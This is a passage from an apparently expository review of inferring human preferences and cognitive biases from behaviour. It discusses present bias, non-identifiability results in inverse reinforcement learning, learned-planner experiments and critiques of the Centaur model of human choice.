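All of these methods treat users as passive, but people may choose what to click in order to influence later recommendations. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose system 2 decides whether to open an item and whose system 1 decides how long to stay. If a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a useful one for four, a platform that maximises viewing time benefits from recommending the useful one only if the person opens the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time. Refusing the tempting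 video means giving up enjoyment now, so only people who plan far enough ahead will do it. Shirali proves that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead people need to plan. Because people may refuse videos to change their recommendations, an analyst may see someone refuse a video they would have enjoyed.

### The choice to side with system 2

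With hyperbolic discounting, today's self and tomorrow's self disagree, and the model doesn't determine which is right. A two-system model includes a deliberate system, called system 2, that persists over time, so an analyst can ask whether a change makes that system better or worse off. Peysakhovich considers this an advantage, provided that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Kleinberg and colleagues also say they side with system 2. Neither assumption comes from the data, and some philosophers doubt that people have an inner rational self to recover.

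*Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a reason to side with system 2. It argues that behavioural signals are poor evidence of second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, and that recommenders relying on those signals steer people away from what they would endorse on reflection. But reflective judgements can also be distorted. Someone may add *Lawrence of Arabia* to their list, and even give it five stars, because they would like to be the kind of person who enjoys it, and a method that relies on ratings would count that as enrichment.

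The methods also identify system 2 by different signs. Peysakhovich's algorithm uses patience, Agarwal and colleagues use lasting effects on return visits, and Masatlioglu and Vu use consistency. These signs can conflict. Suppose someone plans to work all weekend but reliably gives in and calls a friend. Working is the patient choice, but calling is the one they make consistently, and they may be glad afterwards that they called.

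Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as a choice of which self to serve, and suggest letting users make it by offering them either the paper's recommender or one based on engagement. They predict that users would always pick the paper's recommender, because it serves the self that makes the choice. That prediction assumes that users are asked before they start watching for the evening. The same person might choose differently if asked halfway through a run of cat videos.

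## What behaviour alone cannot determine

An analyst who sides with system 2 may still be unable to infer its values from behaviour. Suppose the analyst has watched someone long enough to know the person's policy exactly. Mindermann and Armstrong show that if the analyst doesn't know the planner, this policy is compatible with every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst who knows the planner, including how the person discounts. The policy then excludes most reward functions, but those that remain can imply different conclusions about what the person should do.

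### When the planner is unknown

For any policy a person follows, we can define a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Any reward function paired with this planner reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour is no evidence against any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial. They add that the planner is hardly more constrained, because any planner that can produce the policy will do so for some reward function.

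The running example shows what this freedom allows. The person takes a temptation worth 8 on the spot instead of waiting one period for something worth 10, but picks the 10 when choosing in advance. Leaving out noise, here are five explanations of the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What would serve the person best |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, β = 0.7 | Temptation 8, later option 10 | The later option |
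| Indifferent: follows the policy and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Whatever the person already does |
| Greedy, with both signs reversed: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The opposite of whatever the person does |
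| Present-biased, with both signs reversed | Temptation −8, later option −10 | The temptation |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the middle three rows degenerate because each copies the policy into the planner or the reward function. On the greedy account, the person never makes a mistake, and on its reversed version, they make the worst possible choice every time. The last row negates the first row's reward function, and its planner flips the sign of every reward before choosing as the first row's planner does. The two sign changes cancel, so both rows predict the same choices, but a helper who believed the last row would always give the person the temptation.

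Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are much less serious than not knowing the planner. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which option is better. An analyst can resolve other ambiguities by watching an agent that always chooses optimally in enough different environments. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that is indifferent to the rewards can match whatever the person does in each of them.

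The proof still applies if the analyst asks the person what they prefer, because the answer is also behaviour. If the person says "I wish I had waited", the policy includes that remark, and all five explanations reproduce it. The remark is evidence for the first row only if the analyst assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable but can't be established from behaviour alone.

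### How wrong the analyst could be

Regret is the difference between the best reward the person could have had and the reward they get. Suppose an assistant chooses for someone and knows only that each of two options is worth between −10 and 10. If it always picks the same option, the regret could be as high as 20. If it tosses a coin, the regret is at most 10 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average.

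The general argument also reverses the sign of the reward. Under some reward function R, let M be the highest total reward available, m the lowest, and V the total that the assistant's policy earns. The assistant's regret is M − V. If the true reward function is −R instead, the best available total is −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. If R is the reward function with the largest gap between M and m, that gap is the greatest regret possible, so every policy risks at least half of it.

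*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved this bound for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. Mindermann and Armstrong apply it to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of the best policy. A conference reviewer of their paper thought this step took little work and that their result about simplicity was the important one.

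A worst-case bound doesn't show how likely the worst case is, but an analyst who considers reversed explanations as probable as ordinary ones also does badly on average. In the earlier table of three explanations, ten choices made in advance left the analyst 99.8 percent sure that the later option was better. If we add a sign-reversed copy of each explanation, with the same prior probability as the original, each copy predicts the same choices as its original and so ends up with the same posterior probability. The analyst is then 50 percent sure that the later option is better, and observing more choices wouldn't change that. The original analysis reached a confident answer only because it left out the reversed explanations.

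### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's main argument is that this preference does not rule out the strange planners. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

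Given the shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, we need only a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward function gives an action 1 if the policy takes it and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. Every degenerate pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

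How much longer one planner-reward pair is than another depends on the programming language used to describe them. A language could use the single character "0" for the correct planner and reward function, and require millions of characters for everything else. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations they need add only a few bits. Under that definition, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function hardly changes a pair's length. They call the versions of these results without the definition semi-formal, because there is no generally accepted account of which languages are reasonable.

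A pair only slightly longer than the shortest can still be much less probable. In a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. A small constant difference in length could therefore determine which pair is most probable, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the true one. For example, a program that minimises reward needs no more code than one that maximises it.

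To show that simplicity would lead an analyst astray, Mindermann and Armstrong also need to claim that the pair most people would consider reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give three reasons. First, a reasonable pair has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the person would need to include both effects. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even for the same individual, so choosing one set of judgements takes extra information. Third, people have tried for a very long time to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, without success.

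These arguments are suggestive, but they don't establish the conjecture. Showing that a reasonable pair is complicated is not enough, because human behaviour is complicated too. If a brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then have to be built from the reasonable one and would be slightly longer. However, a reasonable pair also determines how far each choice falls short of the best one, which the behaviour does not show. It is an open question whether a short program could compute that from the policy. One reviewer asked for more rigorous support for a similar assumption in the submitted version, but the reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

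Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Penalising slow programs doesn't count against the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action, but Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a shortcut that removes nearly all the extra time. A requirement that the planner and reward function be about equally complex can be met by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

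### Replies to the argument

The planners in these proofs can be any function from rewards to policies, but real people are more constrained. They have limited memory and a long evolutionary history, and no known person reliably chooses what they like least. Evans and colleagues' method considers a short list of human-like planners, and within such a list behaviour can be very informative. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few modest assumptions and plenty of data will be enough to infer preferences. The theorem still applies, however, because the list has to come from somewhere other than the person's choices.

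The missing evidence might come from looking inside the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and takes his confident play as a sign that he has the tens. Calling fits both explanations. If we could read the planner in her head, we might see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, but we would still need to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

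Another reply is that people infer preferences from behaviour all the time. Most observers would agree that a smoker who keeps trying to quit has a problem with self-control rather than a strong preference for smoking. If the inference were impossible, it would be odd for so many people to reach the same answer. Mindermann and Armstrong instead conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. This makes the problem less hopeless, because human judgement could help to supply the assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are correct. People also don't always agree. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to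 a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The argument against simplicity may also prove too much, since it could apply equally to physics. The laws of physics acting on some initial conditions could produce the complete history of the universe, but so could empty initial conditions and one enormous law that lists everything that ever happens. The second account is degenerate in the same way, yet physicists seem able to find the right laws. If simplicity can help them do that, it may also help identify the right preferences.

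A physicist sees the same laws act on many different starting conditions and can set up new ones, whereas an analyst sees a person's planner act on only one reward function, the person's own. The purposes also differ. A degenerate account would often be good enough for prediction, but we want a reward function so that we can help people do better than they do now, and the explanations in the table lead to conflicting advice about how to do that. The comparison with physics weakens the case for the conjecture about length, because the same three kinds of support would apply to the laws of nature. But it gives us no way to tell a reward function from its negative. And if simplicity is not enough in physics either, physicists must also be relying on further assumptions.

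### When the planner is known

Even if the analyst knows exactly how the person plans, how they discount and how noisy their choices are, the reward function is still ambiguous, because value can be shifted from one step to the next without changing any choice.

A person with no biases who doesn't discount the future might wait one period for a treat because the wait and the treat together are worth 10 to them. They would make the same choices whether the treat was worth 10 and the wait nothing, or they enjoyed looking forward to the treat so much that the wait was worth 10 and the treat itself nothing.

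With discounting, the change works like a loan. If next period's rewards count for 0.9 of their value, then receiving 9 now and repaying 10 next period makes no difference to the person. We can attach this loan to any situation, so that the person receives it on the way in and repays it on the way out, whatever they do there. It doesn't make entering the situation any more attractive, and it lowers the value of every action inside by the same amount. Changing a reward function in this way is called potential shaping:

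new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (average of h(s′)) − h(s)

Here h is the size of the repayment attached to each situation, which was 10 in the example, and the average is over the situations s′ that might follow.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for noisy-rational agents who discount exponentially, the policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for maximum causal entropy, a closely related model of choice. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises, because it comes from the model and not from the estimation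 method.

This ambiguity is harmless for an exponential discounter in a fixed environment. If an analyst plans with the person's own δ, every loan cancels out, so even the wrong reward function leads to the right policy. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the treat begins to arrive only half the time, and the person could have a sure 8 instead. Someone who values the treat at 10 now expects only 5 from waiting and takes the 8, while someone who enjoys the wait itself keeps waiting.

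Rawat and Rust describe a robotics experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged ants by two methods and then disabled two of the legs. The reward learned by one method depended on how the ant had moved with all four legs, and that ant failed completely. The other method was designed to separate shaping from the rest of the reward, and its ant learned to crawl.

### Planning without the bias

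A loan that is neutral at one interest rate is a good or bad deal at another. This is a problem for inferring a biased person's reward function and then planning without the bias.

Skalse and Abate extend the earlier results to other kinds of discounting. They prove that the policy of a naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward function up to a suitable version of potential shaping. No simple formula gives the other reward functions that fit the same policy, so they construct them by working backwards from the last choice. They leave the resolute agent as an open problem, because its choices depend on how much time has passed but its reward function cannot.

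Their next theorem concerns an analyst who observes a person with discount function d₁ and wants to plan with a different one, d₂. Unless

d₁(1) / d₁(0) = d₂(1) / d₂(0)

every reward function has a rival that produces identical behaviour under d₁ and different behaviour under d₂. Since d(0) is always 1, the condition is just that the two functions give the same weight to the next period.

The rival adds x to the reward for entering some situation and subtracts x / d₁(1) from the reward for every action that leaves it. To the person, the change is worth x − d₁(1) × x / d₁(1) = 0. To the analyst planning with d₂, it is worth x × (1 − d₂(1) / d₁(1)), which is not zero and grows with x. A large enough x, with the right sign, changes which action looks best to the analyst. Under hyperbolic discounting, the change might still affect choices made several steps earlier. Skalse and Abate avoid this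 by applying it to a situation whose probability no earlier choice affects.

In the β-δ model, the person gives the next period a weight of βδ. An analyst who regards present bias as a mistake wants to plan with δ instead. The two weights are equal only if β = 1, meaning the person has no present bias, so the theorem applies to everyone whose present bias the analyst wants to correct.

In the running example, β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and the temptation is worth 8. Suppose the analyst knows all of this. The person's choices show that waiting for the later option seems worth 7 at the moment of choice, but not how much of the 7 comes from the wait itself:

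| Value of the wait itself | Value of the later reward | Total as the person sees it (β = 0.7) | Total when planning without the bias | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 20 | 7 | 13 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | Wait |
| 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Take the temptation |

In the first section, dividing the 7 by β gave the true value of 10 only because we assumed the wait was worth nothing. The person would have behaved the same way if they enjoyed the wait and didn't care about the reward, and then taking the temptation would have been the right choice.

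Observing choices made in advance doesn't remove the ambiguity. In advance, the temptation seems worth only 5.6 to the person and the later option still seems worth 7. If the last row of the table were true, they would value the later option at only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and commit to the temptation instead. But the analyst can still make the last row fit by supposing that making the commitment is itself worth 2.1, which brings the total back to 7. People do sometimes feel pleased with themselves for making a commitment. The analyst who misread the naive gym member similarly decided that the membership had a value of its own, but that analyst had the wrong discount function, whereas the discount function here is correct.

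### How much the ambiguity matters

An analyst can remove the ambiguity by fixing the value of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that waiting and committing are worth nothing in themselves. Economists often make similar assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story is worth exactly zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model produces wrong rewards while still fitting the observed behaviour perfectly.

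A much weaker assumption is often enough. In the running example, the recommendation changes only if the wait itself is worth more than about 4.7. An analyst who is confident that it is worth no more than 4 knows that the later option is worth at least 8.3 without the bias, and can recommend it without knowing its exact value. If β were 0.99, the recommendation would change only if the wait were worth more than 198 and the later reward less than −190. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies at β = 0.99 as it does at β = 0.5, but it guarantees only that a rival reward function exists, not that it is plausible.

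So the theorem does not establish how large the problem typically is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show how to measure it in a particular application. They consider all the reward functions that fit the evidence, calculate how much performance could suffer from the ambiguity, and choose whatever does best under the least favourable one. This protects against the worst case but can be too cautious if that case is far-fetched. In the running example, the analyst would have to set a limit on the value of waiting, because otherwise the loss could be arbitrarily large.

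The results are also restricted to episodic environments, in which every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps. One reason is that hyperbolic weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an endless stream of small rewards would have no finite value. In episodic environments, the theorem requires only that the person's actions can make at least one situation before the end more or less likely.

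Giving the next period the right weight doesn't guarantee that behaviour will determine the right policy. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with δ = 0.5 both give the next period a weight of 1/2, but they give the period after that 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. Skalse and Abate prove that if two discount functions differ at any delay that can matter, there is some environment in which behaviour under one leaves the right policy under the other undetermined. In their proof, the person either stops at once or starts down a long corridor, and the rival reward function increases the reward for stopping and increases the reward at a distant step in the corridor by more.

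Finally, each rival reward function is built for one environment, with fixed rules about which situations follow from which actions. If the rules change, the loans may no longer balance, and the person's behaviour may reveal their reward function. For exponential discounters, Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. An analyst who already knows the person's planner can therefore use new environments to narrow down the rewards, but an analyst who doesn't know the planner still cannot tell whether the person is present-biased or has every sign reversed.

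## Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues' method can find only the biases that someone has written into it. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by training a neural network to imitate a planner, whatever its biases, and then using the network to infer a reward function from behaviour.

An analyst who assumes the wrong bias may misjudge what a person prefers. For example, an analyst who wrongly attributed a graduate student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that relied on this inference might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

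### Assumptions in place of a list

Behaviour alone cannot determine the planner, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, which lets the analyst pool evidence from many tasks. But a planner with every sign reversed could also be the same in every task, so they add the assumption either that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

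Knowing some rewards helps the analyst infer others. Suppose the analyst knows that the two options in the running example are worth 8 now and 10 next period, and can therefore infer from the person's choices that β is 0.7. If the same person is later indifferent between a pleasure worth 8 now and a meal of unknown value next period, the meal must be worth 8 / 0.7 = 11.4. An analyst who had not seen the first task would have inferred 8.

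This works only if β is the same in both tasks. If β is 0.7 for money but 0.9 for food, the meal is worth 8.9 and the analyst has overcorrected. Shah and colleagues call a shared bias a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different kinds of task.

Assuming that the person plans near-optimally doesn't require any known rewards. This assumption rules out the reversed planner, but it doesn't determine how far or in what way the person falls short of the best plan.

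### Two algorithms

A standard way to plan a route on a map is to calculate a value for every square in repeated rounds. Each round sets a square's value to its own reward plus the value of the best square within reach. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which carries out ten such rounds but can learn its own version of the updating rule, such as one that gives nearby rewards too much weight.

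The computer can calculate how a small change to any number in the network, or to any reward on the map, would alter the predicted moves. It can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until its moves match the demonstrator's, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards. When some rewards are known, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the planner on the maps with known rewards.
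2. Keep that planner fixed and adjust the rewards on the other maps until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

When no rewards are known, the algorithm starts with an optimal planner:

1. Generate random maps with random rewards, and compute what an optimal agent would do on them.
2. Train the planner to imitate that agent.
3. Keep the planner fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the real demonstrator's behaviour.
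4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together, so that the planner can move away from optimality where this improves the fit.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14-by-14 maps, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal, and two discounted hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated. A myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead. The last two misjudged where their moves would take them, one being overconfident and the other underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A demonstration was a complete policy for one map, showing what the agent would do from every square. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner.

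To score a method, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it would collect. The table gives percentages, with the noise-free and noisy demonstrators averaged separately:

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes a noisy-rational demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
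| Planner learned with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

### What the comparisons show

The first five rows use the same kind of network and differ only in how it was trained. On average, learning the planner beat both of the usual assumptions, but without noise, assuming an optimal demonstrator worked just as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often reaches the best square in the end, so an analyst who assumes optimality identifies that square correctly. Going there and staying is nearly the best plan, even if the other inferred rewards are wrong.

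The noisy hyperbolic discounters are a better test of whether the network learned a bias. The planner learned with known rewards got 98.5 percent for the naive discounter and 99 percent for the sophisticated one, compared with 77 and 75 percent for the network that assumed noisy rationality. Without known rewards, the learned planner got 76 and 77 percent, about the same as assuming no bias. This may be because the algorithm starts with an unbiased planner, which can stay unchanged if changing the rewards is enough to explain a choice.

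The near-optimal start was still essential. Without it, training could produce any pair of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, and the inferred rewards were almost worthless. A variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards alternately scored −3.9 percent, so its plans collected more penalties than rewards.

When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner, which assumed optimality, scored 98.1 percent. The network that made the same assumption scored 87.3 percent, and the learned planners did about as well as that network. Since the demonstrator had no bias, the 11-point gap comes from the network's imprecise planning.

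For the noise-free hyperbolic discounters, the exact planner got 96 and 97 percent even though it assumed they had no bias. The planner that had learned from known rewards got 91 and 92 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that they lost far more through approximate planning than they gained by learning the bias, and that methods will need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. Their conclusion fits the noise-free results, but with noisy demonstrators, which are more like people, the exact planner fell to 48 percent and the learned planners did much better.

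The experiments used complete policies for thousands of maps, which is more data than any real person could supply. The results suggest that a network can learn hyperbolic discounting if it sees enough choices with known rewards, but is unlikely to learn it from a general assumption that people are nearly optimal.

### Estimating a few parameters

A less ambitious approach is to write down the form of a bias and estimate only its strength, as Evans and colleagues did with discounting. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* does this for attention. In its model, a driver forms a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects, and then plans perfectly as if the picture were complete:

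P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + attention weights of those objects)

A plan's value is what it would actually achieve, so people tend to notice whatever matters for their route. The number of objects in their mental picture stands for mental effort, and the attention weights are their biases. For example, someone who learned to drive in a warm place might have a negative weight for ice and often leave it out of that picture.

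The researchers created 1,000 simulated drivers with random weights for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each on small grid maps. They searched for the weights that made each driver's trips most likely. This recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not those for parked cars. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward and hitting a parked car subtracts 100, so overlooking a car in the way can lower the reward by 200. A driver will notice that car whether the weight for parked cars is 50 or −50, so the trips look the same.

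They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add noise and a bonus for driving on ice, and change the discount rate. The best fit was a driver who sometimes failed to reach the goal and mostly visited one of two ice patches, although the real driver visited both about equally. So a bias can affect behavior in ways that a simple change in rewards doesn't reproduce. A more flexible reward function could have matched how often the driver made each move, because, as Rawat and Rust show, every policy has some reward function that fits it.

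A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while the researchers simulated 215 biased drivers whose attention depended on how nearby vehicles were moving. The method recovered the biases reliably from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. In all of these tests, the researchers gave the method the drivers' reward function. It has not yet inferred rewards and attention together, or estimated the biases of real people.

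*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* does use human data and also infers the reward function. It assumes that a person always wants the same things but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. The model has one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network, called a router, assigns a probability to each planning depth based on the current situation.

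During training, one network learns to distinguish people's moves from the model's, and the part of it that scores each move serves as the reward function. The policies learn to earn that reward, which makes their moves harder to distinguish from human ones. The router learns after the policies are fixed.

The data came from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The researchers tested the models on road layouts and traffic that they had kept out of training, and counted how often the model's most probable move was the one the person made:

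| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary with the situation added 3 to 4 percentage points over a fixed mixture. It seems to have had less effect on the inferred preferences. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on average in the road-crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from two training runs of the new method correlated only slightly better with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87.

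The inferred rewards differed from simple summaries of behaviour. In the road-crossing task, they were higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation that the researchers compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them. The model can therefore represent people who wait for a gap in the traffic without assigning a higher reward to waiting.

The researchers compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers to check whether it reflected something real. More anxious people varied their planning depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well they did at the task. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), but that measure of foresight was only weakly reproducible across training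 runs. The method is promising but not yet a dependable way to measure how far ahead someone looks.

### Fitting human choices on a large scale

Other researchers have prioritized predicting choices. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They used a neural network to find the utility curve that best predicted the choices, rather than picking a formula themselves, and then gradually relaxed the constraints on the network.

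When the network learned only a utility curve, it correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4 percent of new problems. Adding a curve for probability weights, as in prospect theory, raised this to 82.3 percent. An unrestricted network that could use everything about both gambles reached 84.8 percent. Part of the improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which neither expected utility nor the usual form of prospect theory allows.

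Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that did almost as well, at 84.2 percent. It has two utility curves, one loss-averse and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two curves for weighting probabilities. A network takes both gambles as input and sets the mix of curves. The mix of utility curves depends mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and how much the outcomes vary.

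The best-fitting amount of loss aversion changes from problem to problem, which is more evidence against correcting everyone's choices with a single λ. The model does not determine which curve represents the underlying preference. People may value gains and losses equally but show a bias in some gambles, or losses may really matter more to them in those gambles. Both accounts predict the same choices. Peterson and colleagues call their theory descriptive and leave the question of what people ought to choose to later work.

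Centaur, the model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), covers many more kinds of decision. The researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

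Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen, and it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models, including a version of prospect theory, in all but one experiment. On a typical choice, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the option the person chose, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. It also did well when they changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested it on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

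Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit these models to each participant separately, but the comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. Their main objection is that predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone keeps choosing the better of two slot machines and switches soon after the other one becomes better. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

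Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem when they let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, some runs never adapted. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues, however, had simulated the same task and reported human-like scores and exploration. Science (2025) reported other critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far too many digits and had superhuman reaction times.

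Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what Centaur's predictions depend on. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to choose the option labelled J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. When the text contained only the sequence of past choices, it still predicted better than they did in two.

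The model predicted best with the original instructions, so it uses them to some extent. Past choices are legitimate evidence about a person, but a model that relies heavily on patterns in those choices may fail when the rules change.

There is also evidence that Centaur has learned something general. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had an automated system invent theories of how people choose between products and test them on Centaur alone. The two resulting theories predicted people's choices in ten real experiments with errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two standard theories the system started with. Theories the system had developed from those human experiments had errors of 0.018. The task was close to ones in Centaur's training data, and Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants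 for tasks that aren't.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A model can predict people well without separating what they want from how they go wrong. Shah and colleagues provide a striking example. They kept the inferred rewards, moved the walls on each map, and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Moves predicted | Share of possible reward obtained |
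|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Planner learned with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the demonstrator's steps was nearly useless for inferring what the demonstrator wanted, and the least accurate predictor was the most useful for this. Several moves are often equally good on these maps, so a planner can identify the right destination and still predict the wrong step.

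A bad set of rewards can give good predictions because the planner and the rewards were trained together, and only their combined predictions have to match the data. For example, reversing every sign in both the true planner and the true rewards would give a pair that predicts the moves just as well.

The foresight study supports the same conclusion. Direct imitation predicted people's moves better than any method that inferred rewards, but it contains no reward function that could be used to help them. Centaur also predicts choices without dividing them into a reward function and a planner. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs cannot show that the process behind them is human-like.

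Even a perfect model of the on-the-spot choices in the running example would fit all three earlier explanations equally well, so better predictions would not remove the difficulty. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, with one kind of fixed bias, an analyst who sees only actions can never tell biased users from unbiased ones, even by watching them in different environments.

One response is to use an accurate predictor to develop a model that people can read, with separate parameters for values and biases. Binz and colleagues did this for choices between products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model missed, then revised the simple model until it fitted as well as Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write psychological models as program code. It matched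 or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models. However, *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues that converting a predictive model into an equally accurate readable one is sometimes computationally intractable. Even with a readable model, someone still has to decide which parameters count as biases.

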